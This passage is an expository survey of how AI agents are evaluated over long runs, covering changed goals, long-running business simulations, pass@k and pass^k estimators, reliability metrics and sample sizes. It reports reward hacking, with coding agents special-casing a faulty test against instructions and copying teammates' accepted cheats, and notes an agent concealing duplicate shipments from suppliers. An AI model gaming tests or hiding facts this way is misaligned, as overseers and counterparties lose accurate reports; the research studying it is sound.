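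Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduces the effect, with scores at least 31% lower when requests arrive in pieces. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers newer models, but its control is weaker because the follow-ups are different requests from the openings. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 74.7% of the opening requests and 68.6% of the second follow-up requests, and the gap for other models ranged from 2 to 16 points. The judge also isn't given tool results from earlier requests, so a fact that the agent correctly reuses may look unsupported. *ToolTurns* warns that the decline does not isolate the effect of depending on earlier dialogue. In 56% of its dialogues, GPT-OSS answered in plain text without calling the tool that closes a request, and this failure to follow the test's format accounts for part of its decline.

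### When the user changes the goal

The users in Laban and Hayashi's experiment only added information. When a user changes their mind, the outdated instruction stays in the agent's context, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that frontier models sometimes treat such outdated content as still in force.

When a request changes, an agent that acts also has to update the environment. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university on a map website. Partway through, the user changes the starting point to Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stays in the website's "From" field, so the agent reports times for the wrong journey. The scheduling assistant could make a similar mistake by moving Dana's meeting to 4 pm but leaving the room booked for 3 pm.

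The InterruptBench benchmark adapts 165 web tasks so that the user adds, corrects or withdraws a detail during the run. The test software first records a run with only the initial request. It then replays that run, usually to the 60% point, and inserts the new message, so the history before the interruption is identical to the recorded one.

When the user interrupted to add a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% in the uninterrupted runs. The uninterrupted agent never receives that detail, so this comparison shows that Opus used the message but not whether the interruption did any harm. Measuring harm requires a third version in which the user gives the complete request at the start. There is a hint of harm in the runs with three updates, where Opus succeeded in 42% of tasks, compared with 52 to 55% after a single addition, correction or withdrawal.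 The final request is the same in all of these runs, but the mix of changes differs.

Opus did better when the interruption came later, succeeding in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that later interruptions help large models and hurt smaller ones. The evidence about smaller models is unreliable, because the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions, on all five websites. Haiku's figure at the 60% position is also inconsistent, at 28% in these results but 38% in the paper's main results for additions.

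Recovery from a changed goal can also be measured in several ways. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) separately count the turns from the change until a customer-service agent acknowledges the new goal, calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. A change counts as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent never achieves the new goal. On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79%, but Claude had the higher task score, 70% against 60%.

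Earlier goals can help as well as hinder. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes which group of tools is the right one during a run, from A to B to C and back to A. The right group's share of Claude Opus 4.8's tool use averaged 34% after the change to C, which was new, and 97% after the return to A. To check whether the particular tools were responsible, the researchers swapped the tools' roles, and the pattern persisted for GPT-5.5. The return to A also comes one change later than C, so the agent has had more practice at switching by then.

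### Long waits and long-running businesses

A tester can measure the effect of length by stretching a scenario without adding anything to it. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks in which an agent watches a website and acts when something happens, such as a job advert appearing that mentions a certain skill. The same scripted events took place over either up to 10 minutes or up to 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 had either a tool that pauses for a set time or one that waits until a stated condition seems to hold.

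| GPT-5.4 with | Success, 10 min | Success, 40 min | Median cost, 10 min | Median cost, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tool | 68% | 56% | $1.17 | $4.65 |
| Wait-for-condition tool | 75% | 69% | $0.23 | $0.48 |

An agent with the pause tool checks the page repeatedly, so its context fills with screenshots in which nothing has happened. Most of its failures in the 40-minute version came from giving up before the event. With 100 tasks per condition, the 6-point drop could easily be chance and the 12-point drop is only suggestive. The median reaction time with the pause tool did not get worse, at 42 seconds in the short version and 39 in the long one. But this figure covers only successful runs, so runs in which the agent gave up early don't raise it.

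Tests that simulate a business run for much longer. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which simulates a vending-machine business, reports that agents' performance often deteriorated over time, even though each sub-task was simple. Its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and scores agents on their final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports average final balances over six runs of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from a starting balance of $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy.

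These balances are a weak measure of whether earlier events change an agent's behaviour, because an agent that chooses poor products in January and one that loses track of its stock in October can finish with the same balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, also examines how performance changes over time. A more direct test would stage the same late delivery on day 30 and day 300, with the same cash and stock, and compare the agent's responses.

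The vending runs also show how an agent can apply an earlier decision to later events. According to Andon Labs, Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments from suppliers as a written policy. Once an agent has written down such a rule, it has a precedent for each later shipment.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

The most thorough experiments on precedent are the 17 preregistered ones in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which tested 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. The agents had to write code for problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited special-casing the test and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

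Some agents could also read a file of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Seeing the accepted cheat may not explain the whole difference, because the team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The table separates the effects of the accepted cheat and the instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

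| What the agent saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty file | 6% |
| An empty file and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| The same sentence and one accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, then a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

One precedent therefore raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, which is still a very large effect. The same step raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

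The evidence suggests that a precedent works both by signalling permission and by demonstrating a method. Cheating fell by 28 points when the audit line withdrew the permission but left the method in view. But when the file had no labels and the instructions didn't mention acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the file presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the cheat as a teammate's. An assistant working alone could therefore be affected by its own past actions.

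Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters. A tester who invents a history for an agent may therefore underestimate the effect of a real one, which is a reason to use recorded trajectories.

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In networks of 256 agents that saw each other's unlabelled code, cheating spread during the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The evidence that cheating carries over to a new task is therefore strong within one conversation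 but much weaker beyond it.

After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid concludes that warnings work before the system accepts a cheat and largely fail afterwards. But the experiment varied the label, not the order of events. Testing the claim about timing would require giving the same warning before and after the same acceptance.

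### Measuring behaviour over a run

In an invented example, two assistants each handle 50 events per run, and the tester calculates the share of correct responses at each stage.

| Events | Steady assistant | Fading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 84% | 98% |
| 11–20 | 84% | 96% |
| 21–30 | 84% | 92% |
| 31–40 | 84% | 80% |
| 41–50 | 84% | 54% |
| Whole run | 84% | 84% |

The averages are equal, but by the end of the day the fading assistant gets nearly half its events wrong. Scoring by position reveals this only if each position has the same mix of events, which the tester can arrange by shuffling events between runs. Otherwise a late decline may just mean that the late events were harder, as may be the case in *ToolTurns*.

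Time to first failure suits tasks where one mistake is serious, such as deleting a client's meeting. Let q(t) be the number of runs that first fail at event t, divided by the number that reached event t without a failure. The share of runs with no failure through event t is then

S(t) = (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(t)).

If q is 2% at every event, 82% of runs complete 10 events without a failure but only 36% complete 50. The assistant is as reliable at the end as at the start, but longer runs contain more chances to fail. History dependence should therefore be inferred from a rising q(t), provided the events don't get harder, and not from a falling S(t). If some scenarios are much harder than others, runs of those scenarios tend to fail early and the remaining runs are mostly easy ones, so q(t) can fall even though no agent has improved.

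For recovery after an error, the tester can plant the same error in every run and count the actions until the agent corrects it. Zou and colleagues' curve for interruptions works here as well. If run i takes τᵢ actions to recover, the share of N runs that recover within k actions is

R(k) = (number of runs with τᵢ ≤ k) / N.

The recovery rate includes runs that never recover, whereas SentinelBench's reaction times leave them out. When the interruption in InterruptBench added details, Opus 4.5 recovered in about 50% of runs within 10 actions and in only 55% within 30, so most runs that recovered did so quickly. To test whether an agent handles its own mistakes differently from a user's, the tester can start two sets of runs with the same wrong calendar entry, with the trajectory showing the assistant making the entry in one set and the user making it in the other.

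### Would better memory remove these effects?

All this may reflect poor handling of context, which developers could fix by training models on long conversations, summarising old material or starting a fresh agent for each task. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. *Found in Conversation* trained models to handle requests that arrive in pieces, and recovered 75 to 100% of the lost performance. In SentinelBench, some tasks require the agent to remember a starting value, such as how many likes a post had. With the wait-for-condition tool, the older GPT-4o passed 23% of these tasks and 50% of those with a fixed target, while GPT-5.4 passed 77% and 64%. Vaid's fresh agents, which inherited notes instead of the whole conversation, lost most of the tendency to cheat again.

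Simpler fixes have helped less. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, restating everything at each turn raised GPT-4o's score by only 6 points. Telling agents to rebuild their plans after every new result raised their event-response score by about 3 points in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

Precedent is the hardest case for this reply, because an agent that copies an accepted cheat has read the record correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about what its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 were given the same kind of record and behaved in opposite ways, which points to a difference in how they treat precedents rather than in how much they remember. Deleting the history would remove the precedent, but it would also remove the record that the assistant has already answered Dana. A tester can evaluate a new memory system by running the same pairs of histories with and without it.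 The system should reduce the effect of forty unrelated requests while still letting the assistant recognise the duplicate email.

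## How are many results turned into scores?

If the scheduling assistant handles Dana's duplicate email correctly in eight of ten runs, its success rate is 80%. A user who gets such emails every week would also want to know how likely the assistant is to handle the next several correctly. A developer might ask whether the assistant can find the right response at least once in a few attempts.

### At least one success, or all of them

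The developer's question calls for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of the same scenario succeeds. The user's question calls for pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If p is the true chance of success in one run and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where a developer can run several candidate programs against the tests and keep one that passes. The original τ-bench paper introduced pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where the agent normally gets one attempt at each customer's request.

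A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both metrics from c successes in n runs. The standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b runs from a. The assistant's ten runs contain 45 possible pairs. Its eight successes form 28 of them and its two failures form one. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/45 = 0.978, and the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45 = 0.622.

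*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these estimators assume earlier attempts don't change the external state for later ones. If rooms booked in earlier runs stay booked, the assistant's task gets harder with each run. Testers therefore have to reset the calendar, the rooms and any stored memory between runs.

### When k is close to the number of runs

At k = 8, the same ten runs give an estimate of 1/45 = 0.022, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure. The simpler plug-in estimate raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8⁸ = 0.168. The first estimate is about an eighth of the second, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the assistant has a 2.2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

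The standard estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the whole ten-run test, but the estimate from any one repetition can be far off. Suppose the true chance of success is 80%, so the true pass^8 is 0.168. The table shows the results a tester could get.

| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
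| 10 | 10.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0.000 | 0.058 or less |
| Average | | 0.168 | 0.287 |

The unbiased estimate is usually much too low and occasionally much too high, but its errors average to zero. The plug-in estimate is right when the assistant succeeds eight times, but on average it overstates pass^8 by about 70%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains this bias. When a success rate is raised to a power above 1, overestimating the rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The plug-in estimate understates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports. In the example, the plug-in estimate of pass@2 is 0.96 and the unbiased one is 0.978.

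For a single scenario, k should therefore be well below the number of runs. With 40 successes in 50 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 0.143, close to the plug-in value. When the tester averages over hundreds of scenarios, k can be closer to the number of runs, because the errors of the unbiased estimates largely cancel out. Adding scenarios does not remove the bias of the plug-in estimates.

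It isn't always clear which estimate a published figure uses. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. With k = 20 and 20 runs, the unbiased estimate for a task is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the average must be a whole number of tasks divided by 507. The published 17.60% for Kimi-K3 isn't (89 tasks would be 17.55% and 90 would be 17.75%). It probably comes from the plug-in method, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of 0. The true figures may therefore be lower than these:

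| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points when scored on a single attempt and by 30 points when scored on succeeding twenty times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on at least 78% of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a low pass^k relative to pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. Comparing the two scores only makes sense at a fixed k, because the gap between them widens as k grows for any agent that succeeds on only some attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@20 of almost 1 and a pass^20 of 0.12.

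### Scenarios first, then the average

Testers should calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu advise. Two assistants can have the same overall success rate of 50% but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds in half the scenarios and always fails in the rest, its average pass^5 is 0.5. If the other has a 50% chance of success in every scenario, its average pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power would give about 0.03 for both.

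*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ²-bench in Southeast Asian languages, uses the ratio in the table above, pass^k divided by pass@1, to separate consistency from capability. This ratio estimates how likely the other k − 1 runs of a scenario are to all succeed, given that one has. The separation is only partial, because if an agent has the same chance p of success in every scenario, the ratio is pᵏ⁻¹, which still rises with capability.

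A gap between pass^k and the success rate to the power k can also appear within one scenario. Suppose the mail server is slow on half the days. The assistant succeeds 60% of the time on slow days and 100% of the time on other days, so its overall success rate is 80%. Two runs on the same day both succeed with probability (0.36 + 1)/2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 for independent runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such shared conditions can only raise pass^k, and recommends investigating a large gap before treating the runs as independent.

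### The Princeton reliability metrics

pass^k measures only whether runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrow a wider idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each of their metrics runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

Consistency has three parts. Let T be the number of tasks and p̂ₜ the share of runs of task t that succeed. Then

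outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task with eight successes in ten runs scores 0.36, and a task with five successes scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric to be independent of capability, reasoning that users can plan around failures that occur on the same tasks each time. Scores are inflated when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2.

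Trajectory consistency compares every pair of runs of the same task in two ways:

distribution consistency = 1 − average JSD

sequence consistency = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two runs differ in the proportions of each type of action, and is 0 if the proportions are identical. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of actions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose the assistant searches for rooms, books one, edits the calendar and replies to Dana. In a second run, it edits the calendar first and does the rest in the same order. Distribution consistency is 1, but moving the calendar edit takes one deletion and one insertion, so sequence consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The third part, resource consistency, falls as time, cost and the number of calls vary more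 between runs. The consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under the original ones:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / original accuracy, 1).

Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio for tool faults, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for reworded requests, then average the three. Because the ratio is capped at 1, random variation can lower the score of an agent unaffected by a change but can't raise it, which biases the average downward.

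Predictability depends on how well the agent judges its own work. After each task, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 100. Besides calibration, Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination, which is how often a success has higher confidence than a failure. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This score partly depends on capability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.95, even though neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

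Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations do:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations.

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on a score out of 10 from a language model judge. The cut-offs are debatable because the judge's instructions describe scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula gives them a medium severity of 0.5.

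### Fifteen models and 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the model allowed it.

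Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models.

Some of this lag comes from how the metrics work. If a model raises its success rate on every task from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency is 0.64 both before and after, although its pass^5 rises from almost 0 to 0.59. Most models also scored near the maximum for tool faults and changed interfaces, especially on τ-bench, so these parts of the score had little room to improve. The results are good evidence that newer agents still give different outcomes on identical tasks, but weaker evidence that dependability in the everyday sense has barely improved.

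Rabanser and colleagues found that distribution consistency was much higher than sequence consistency, and they infer that agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Repeated actions can also produce this gap. If the scheduling assistant does its usual four actions but searches for rooms twice, distribution consistency is about 0.98 and sequence consistency is 0.80, even though the order is the same. The gap therefore probably reflects differences in length as well as order.

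Agents also coped better with tool faults than with reworded requests, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. The difference was clearest on GAIA, where rewording caused large drops for several models, while most frontier models lost little on τ-bench.

But the faults were mild, because most cleared before the agent saw an error. The test software starts a fault on 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error to the agent. The agent therefore meets a lasting fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, compared with 10% by default in Gaia2's noise condition. The reworded requests affected the whole task and included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some also changed its difficulty. In one published example, a question about the population of the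 capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a question about the population of Paris. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would handle a serious outage better than an unusual phrasing.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the same tasks every time, which raises their outcome consistency score. The researchers give a similar explanation for the models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

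The paper acknowledges several limits. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold could produce a different profile. A language model judged safety, which introduces errors. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to perform best.

### Mean, worst case, profile or hard limit

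Any suite with several scenarios or metrics needs a rule for combining the results. The mean is the most common rule and uses all the data, but it can hide large differences. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls were probably due to chance. A developer whose customers mostly need one of the affected tasks should still check the new version on that task before switching to it.

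The worst-case rule uses only the lowest score across variants or groups of scenarios. In Li and colleagues' results, the three models with the highest averages come out in reverse order under this rule:

| Model | Average | Worst of five business areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 57.5% |

Each area has about 100 tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference. The average is the better guide if a company's requests resemble the full mix of tasks. The worst score matters more if every department has to rely on the agent, or if the company doesn't know what mix of requests to expect.

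Worst-case scores can mislead when there are many variants and few runs of each. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten variants, and the tester runs each variant five times. There is a 95% chance that at least one variant will score 60% or lower. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users different personalities and found success rates of 50% and 100% for different users on the same task. Such a gap would matter for an agent serving the public, but the experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks. A tester should rerun the worst variant before reporting its score.

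A profile reports the scores separately, which shows a developer what to fix and lets a buyer look first at the metrics that matter for a given use. However, comparing two profiles may not produce a clear winner. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard profile for each agent that a bank deploys. It states how independently the agent may act, what setting it may act in, which actions it may take and what controls apply. Each of these four statements gets an evidence level of 1 if the bank only asserts it, 2 if the bank has tested it, and 3 if an independent assessor has tested it. The overall level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence for one statement can't make up for weak evidence for another.

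Hsu and colleagues also set hard limits, which they call floors. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. For the scheduling assistant, one floor could be that it never deletes a booking that its user doesn't own. They advise setting the floors before the runs, so that a tester can't relax a limit after seeing the result. Testers also need to fix the number of runs in advance, because fewer runs make a floor of zero violations easier to pass. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of getting through 20 runs without a violation, but a 37% chance of getting through 100.

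Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. They treat safety as a separate hard limit because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. If safety made up a quarter of the score, an agent that behaved perfectly in 99% of runs and did catastrophic harm in the other 1% would lose only 0.0025 points, which a trivial gain in consistency could offset.

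This is a strong argument, and it applies to the safety score itself. That agent scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits only minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of runs also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A tester who wants to rule out catastrophic acts therefore needs to count violations at each level of severity and set a separate limit for the most severe ones.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

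Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability in ways that matter. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can find the cause or send those tasks to a person, but neither remedy works well if it fails on different tasks each time. One objection to measuring reliability is that it will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. They reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve.

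The reply is convincing for agents with similar accuracy. The objection still partly holds over time, since pass^k must rise if an agent becomes more likely to succeed in every scenario. Milletarì and Kundu's comparison suggests that the two can also improve separately. After the extra training, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded more often on a single attempt, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems to have made it more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

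The other objection is that consistency can be undesirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't return the same ideas every time, and an agent that can reach a goal by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree that trajectory consistency suits some uses better than others. Developers who have to audit an agent's steps will value it, while others can give it less weight, leave it out or use it only to diagnose problems. Trajectory consistency makes up a ninth of the default overall score, so leaving it out could change the ranking of closely matched agents. Developers who adjust the weights should do so before they see the results, and publish the separate scores so that others can apply their own weights.

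## How many scenarios and runs are enough?

Suppose the scheduling assistant succeeds in 160 of 200 runs, a measured success rate of 80%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. How much it could differ depends partly on how the tester divides the runs between new scenarios and repeats of the same ones.

### Variation between scenarios and between runs

Each scenario has a true success probability p for a given agent. Let B be the variance of p across scenarios. Let W be the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result within a scenario. If the tester draws T scenarios at random from a wider population and runs each one K times, the variance of the suite's average score is

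B/T + W/(TK).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. For example, B = 0.04 and W = 0.12 fit an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on average, where each scenario's success rate typically differs from that average by 20 percentage points. The table uses these values to compare three ways to divide 200 runs.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | B/T | W/(TK) | Standard error |
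|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.0040 | 0.0006 | 0.068 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.028 |

Even with unlimited runs, 50 scenarios can't bring the standard error below 0.028, which 200 scenarios reach with one run each.

This comparison leaves out the cost of writing and checking scenarios. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per scenario is √(cW/B). If a new scenario costs as much as 12 runs, the values above give √(12 × 3) = 6 runs per scenario.

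Repeated runs are also needed to estimate pass^k, separate W from B, and find which scenarios the agent fails often. They are particularly useful when the tester cares only about the scenarios in the suite, such as a company's list of required behaviours. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the B/T term then disappears, so enough runs can make the remaining error as small as the tester likes.

### How noisy are agents in practice?

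*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured the variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which agents fix problems in real software. It tested 12 configurations, combining three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a three-point gain measured with one run per task could easily be luck.

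Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because details such as rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

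The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. For a standard deviation σ, detecting a difference Δ between two agents takes about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. That is 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. These numbers cover only the noise on a fixed set of tasks. They also imply that W was about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, close to the value in the example above.

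Agents differ widely in how consistent their results are from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.25 in the example, so variation within tasks makes up the other 75%. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35, and variation within tasks made up 34% of the total. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Astra passed 42 tasks every time, failed six every time and passed the other two in four of the five runs. Variation within tasks was therefore only about 7% of the total, and extra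 runs would have added very little.

At the other extreme, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model's score on a single business-software task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that all started from the same state. Testers should therefore estimate W from a small pilot, such as 30 scenarios with four runs each, rather than assume a typical value.

Some of the apparent noise may come from the test setup. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of exhausted credit or a crashed test environment before it measures an agent's consistency. For the scheduling assistant, a tester should discard a run if the test server crashes, but should keep a run that fails after the staged room-booking timeout, because the timeout is part of the scenario.

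### Pooling results across scenarios

Milletarì and Kundu's hierarchical model extends the variance formula to several levels. Runs give a success rate for each scenario, scenarios give an average for each business area, and areas give an overall average. At each level, the error in the average comes from real differences between the units being averaged and from the error in each unit's own estimate. The model assumes that the units are drawn independently from the same population, but not that their difficulty follows a particular distribution.

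In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, which is too low. A hierarchical calculation, which accounts for runs being grouped by task, gives 0.073, about 2.9 times as large. Counting 100 rewordings of one request as 100 scenarios is a similar mistake.

The model calculates the uncertainty of averages but, unlike other hierarchical models, does not revise the estimates for individual scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each test item as well as the sources of variance. Such models usually pull extreme results towards the average. In a simple version with the values above and four runs per scenario, a scenario's own result gets a weight of B/(B + W/4) = 0.57. One success in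 four runs then gives an estimate of 0.8 − 0.57 × 0.55 = 0.49 instead of 0.25. This estimate is more accurate on average, but it can overstate the success rate of a broken scenario, so the tester should rerun any scenario with a very low score.

### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

A developer who has changed the assistant usually wants to know whether it got better or worse. If both versions face the same scenarios, the difficulty they share cancels out. The variance of the average difference is

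D/T + (W₁ + W₂)/(TK),

where D is the variance of the true change across scenarios, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-scenario variances of the two versions. If an update changes every scenario's success rate by the same amount, D is zero.

In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training, the banking scores had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the 14.5-point gap between them had a standard error of only 1.2. Run-to-run noise alone gives about 1.2 points for 104 tasks with 20 runs each, so the published error appears to leave out D. D is probably not small, because the training helped on most tasks but hurt on others. The published error is a good guide to the uncertainty in the change on those 104 tasks, but it understates the uncertainty about banking work in general.

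Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used two paired tests on OSWorld, with three runs of each task in each setting. McNemar's test counts a task as solved only if all three runs succeed. If b tasks become solved after a change and c tasks stop being solved, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c),

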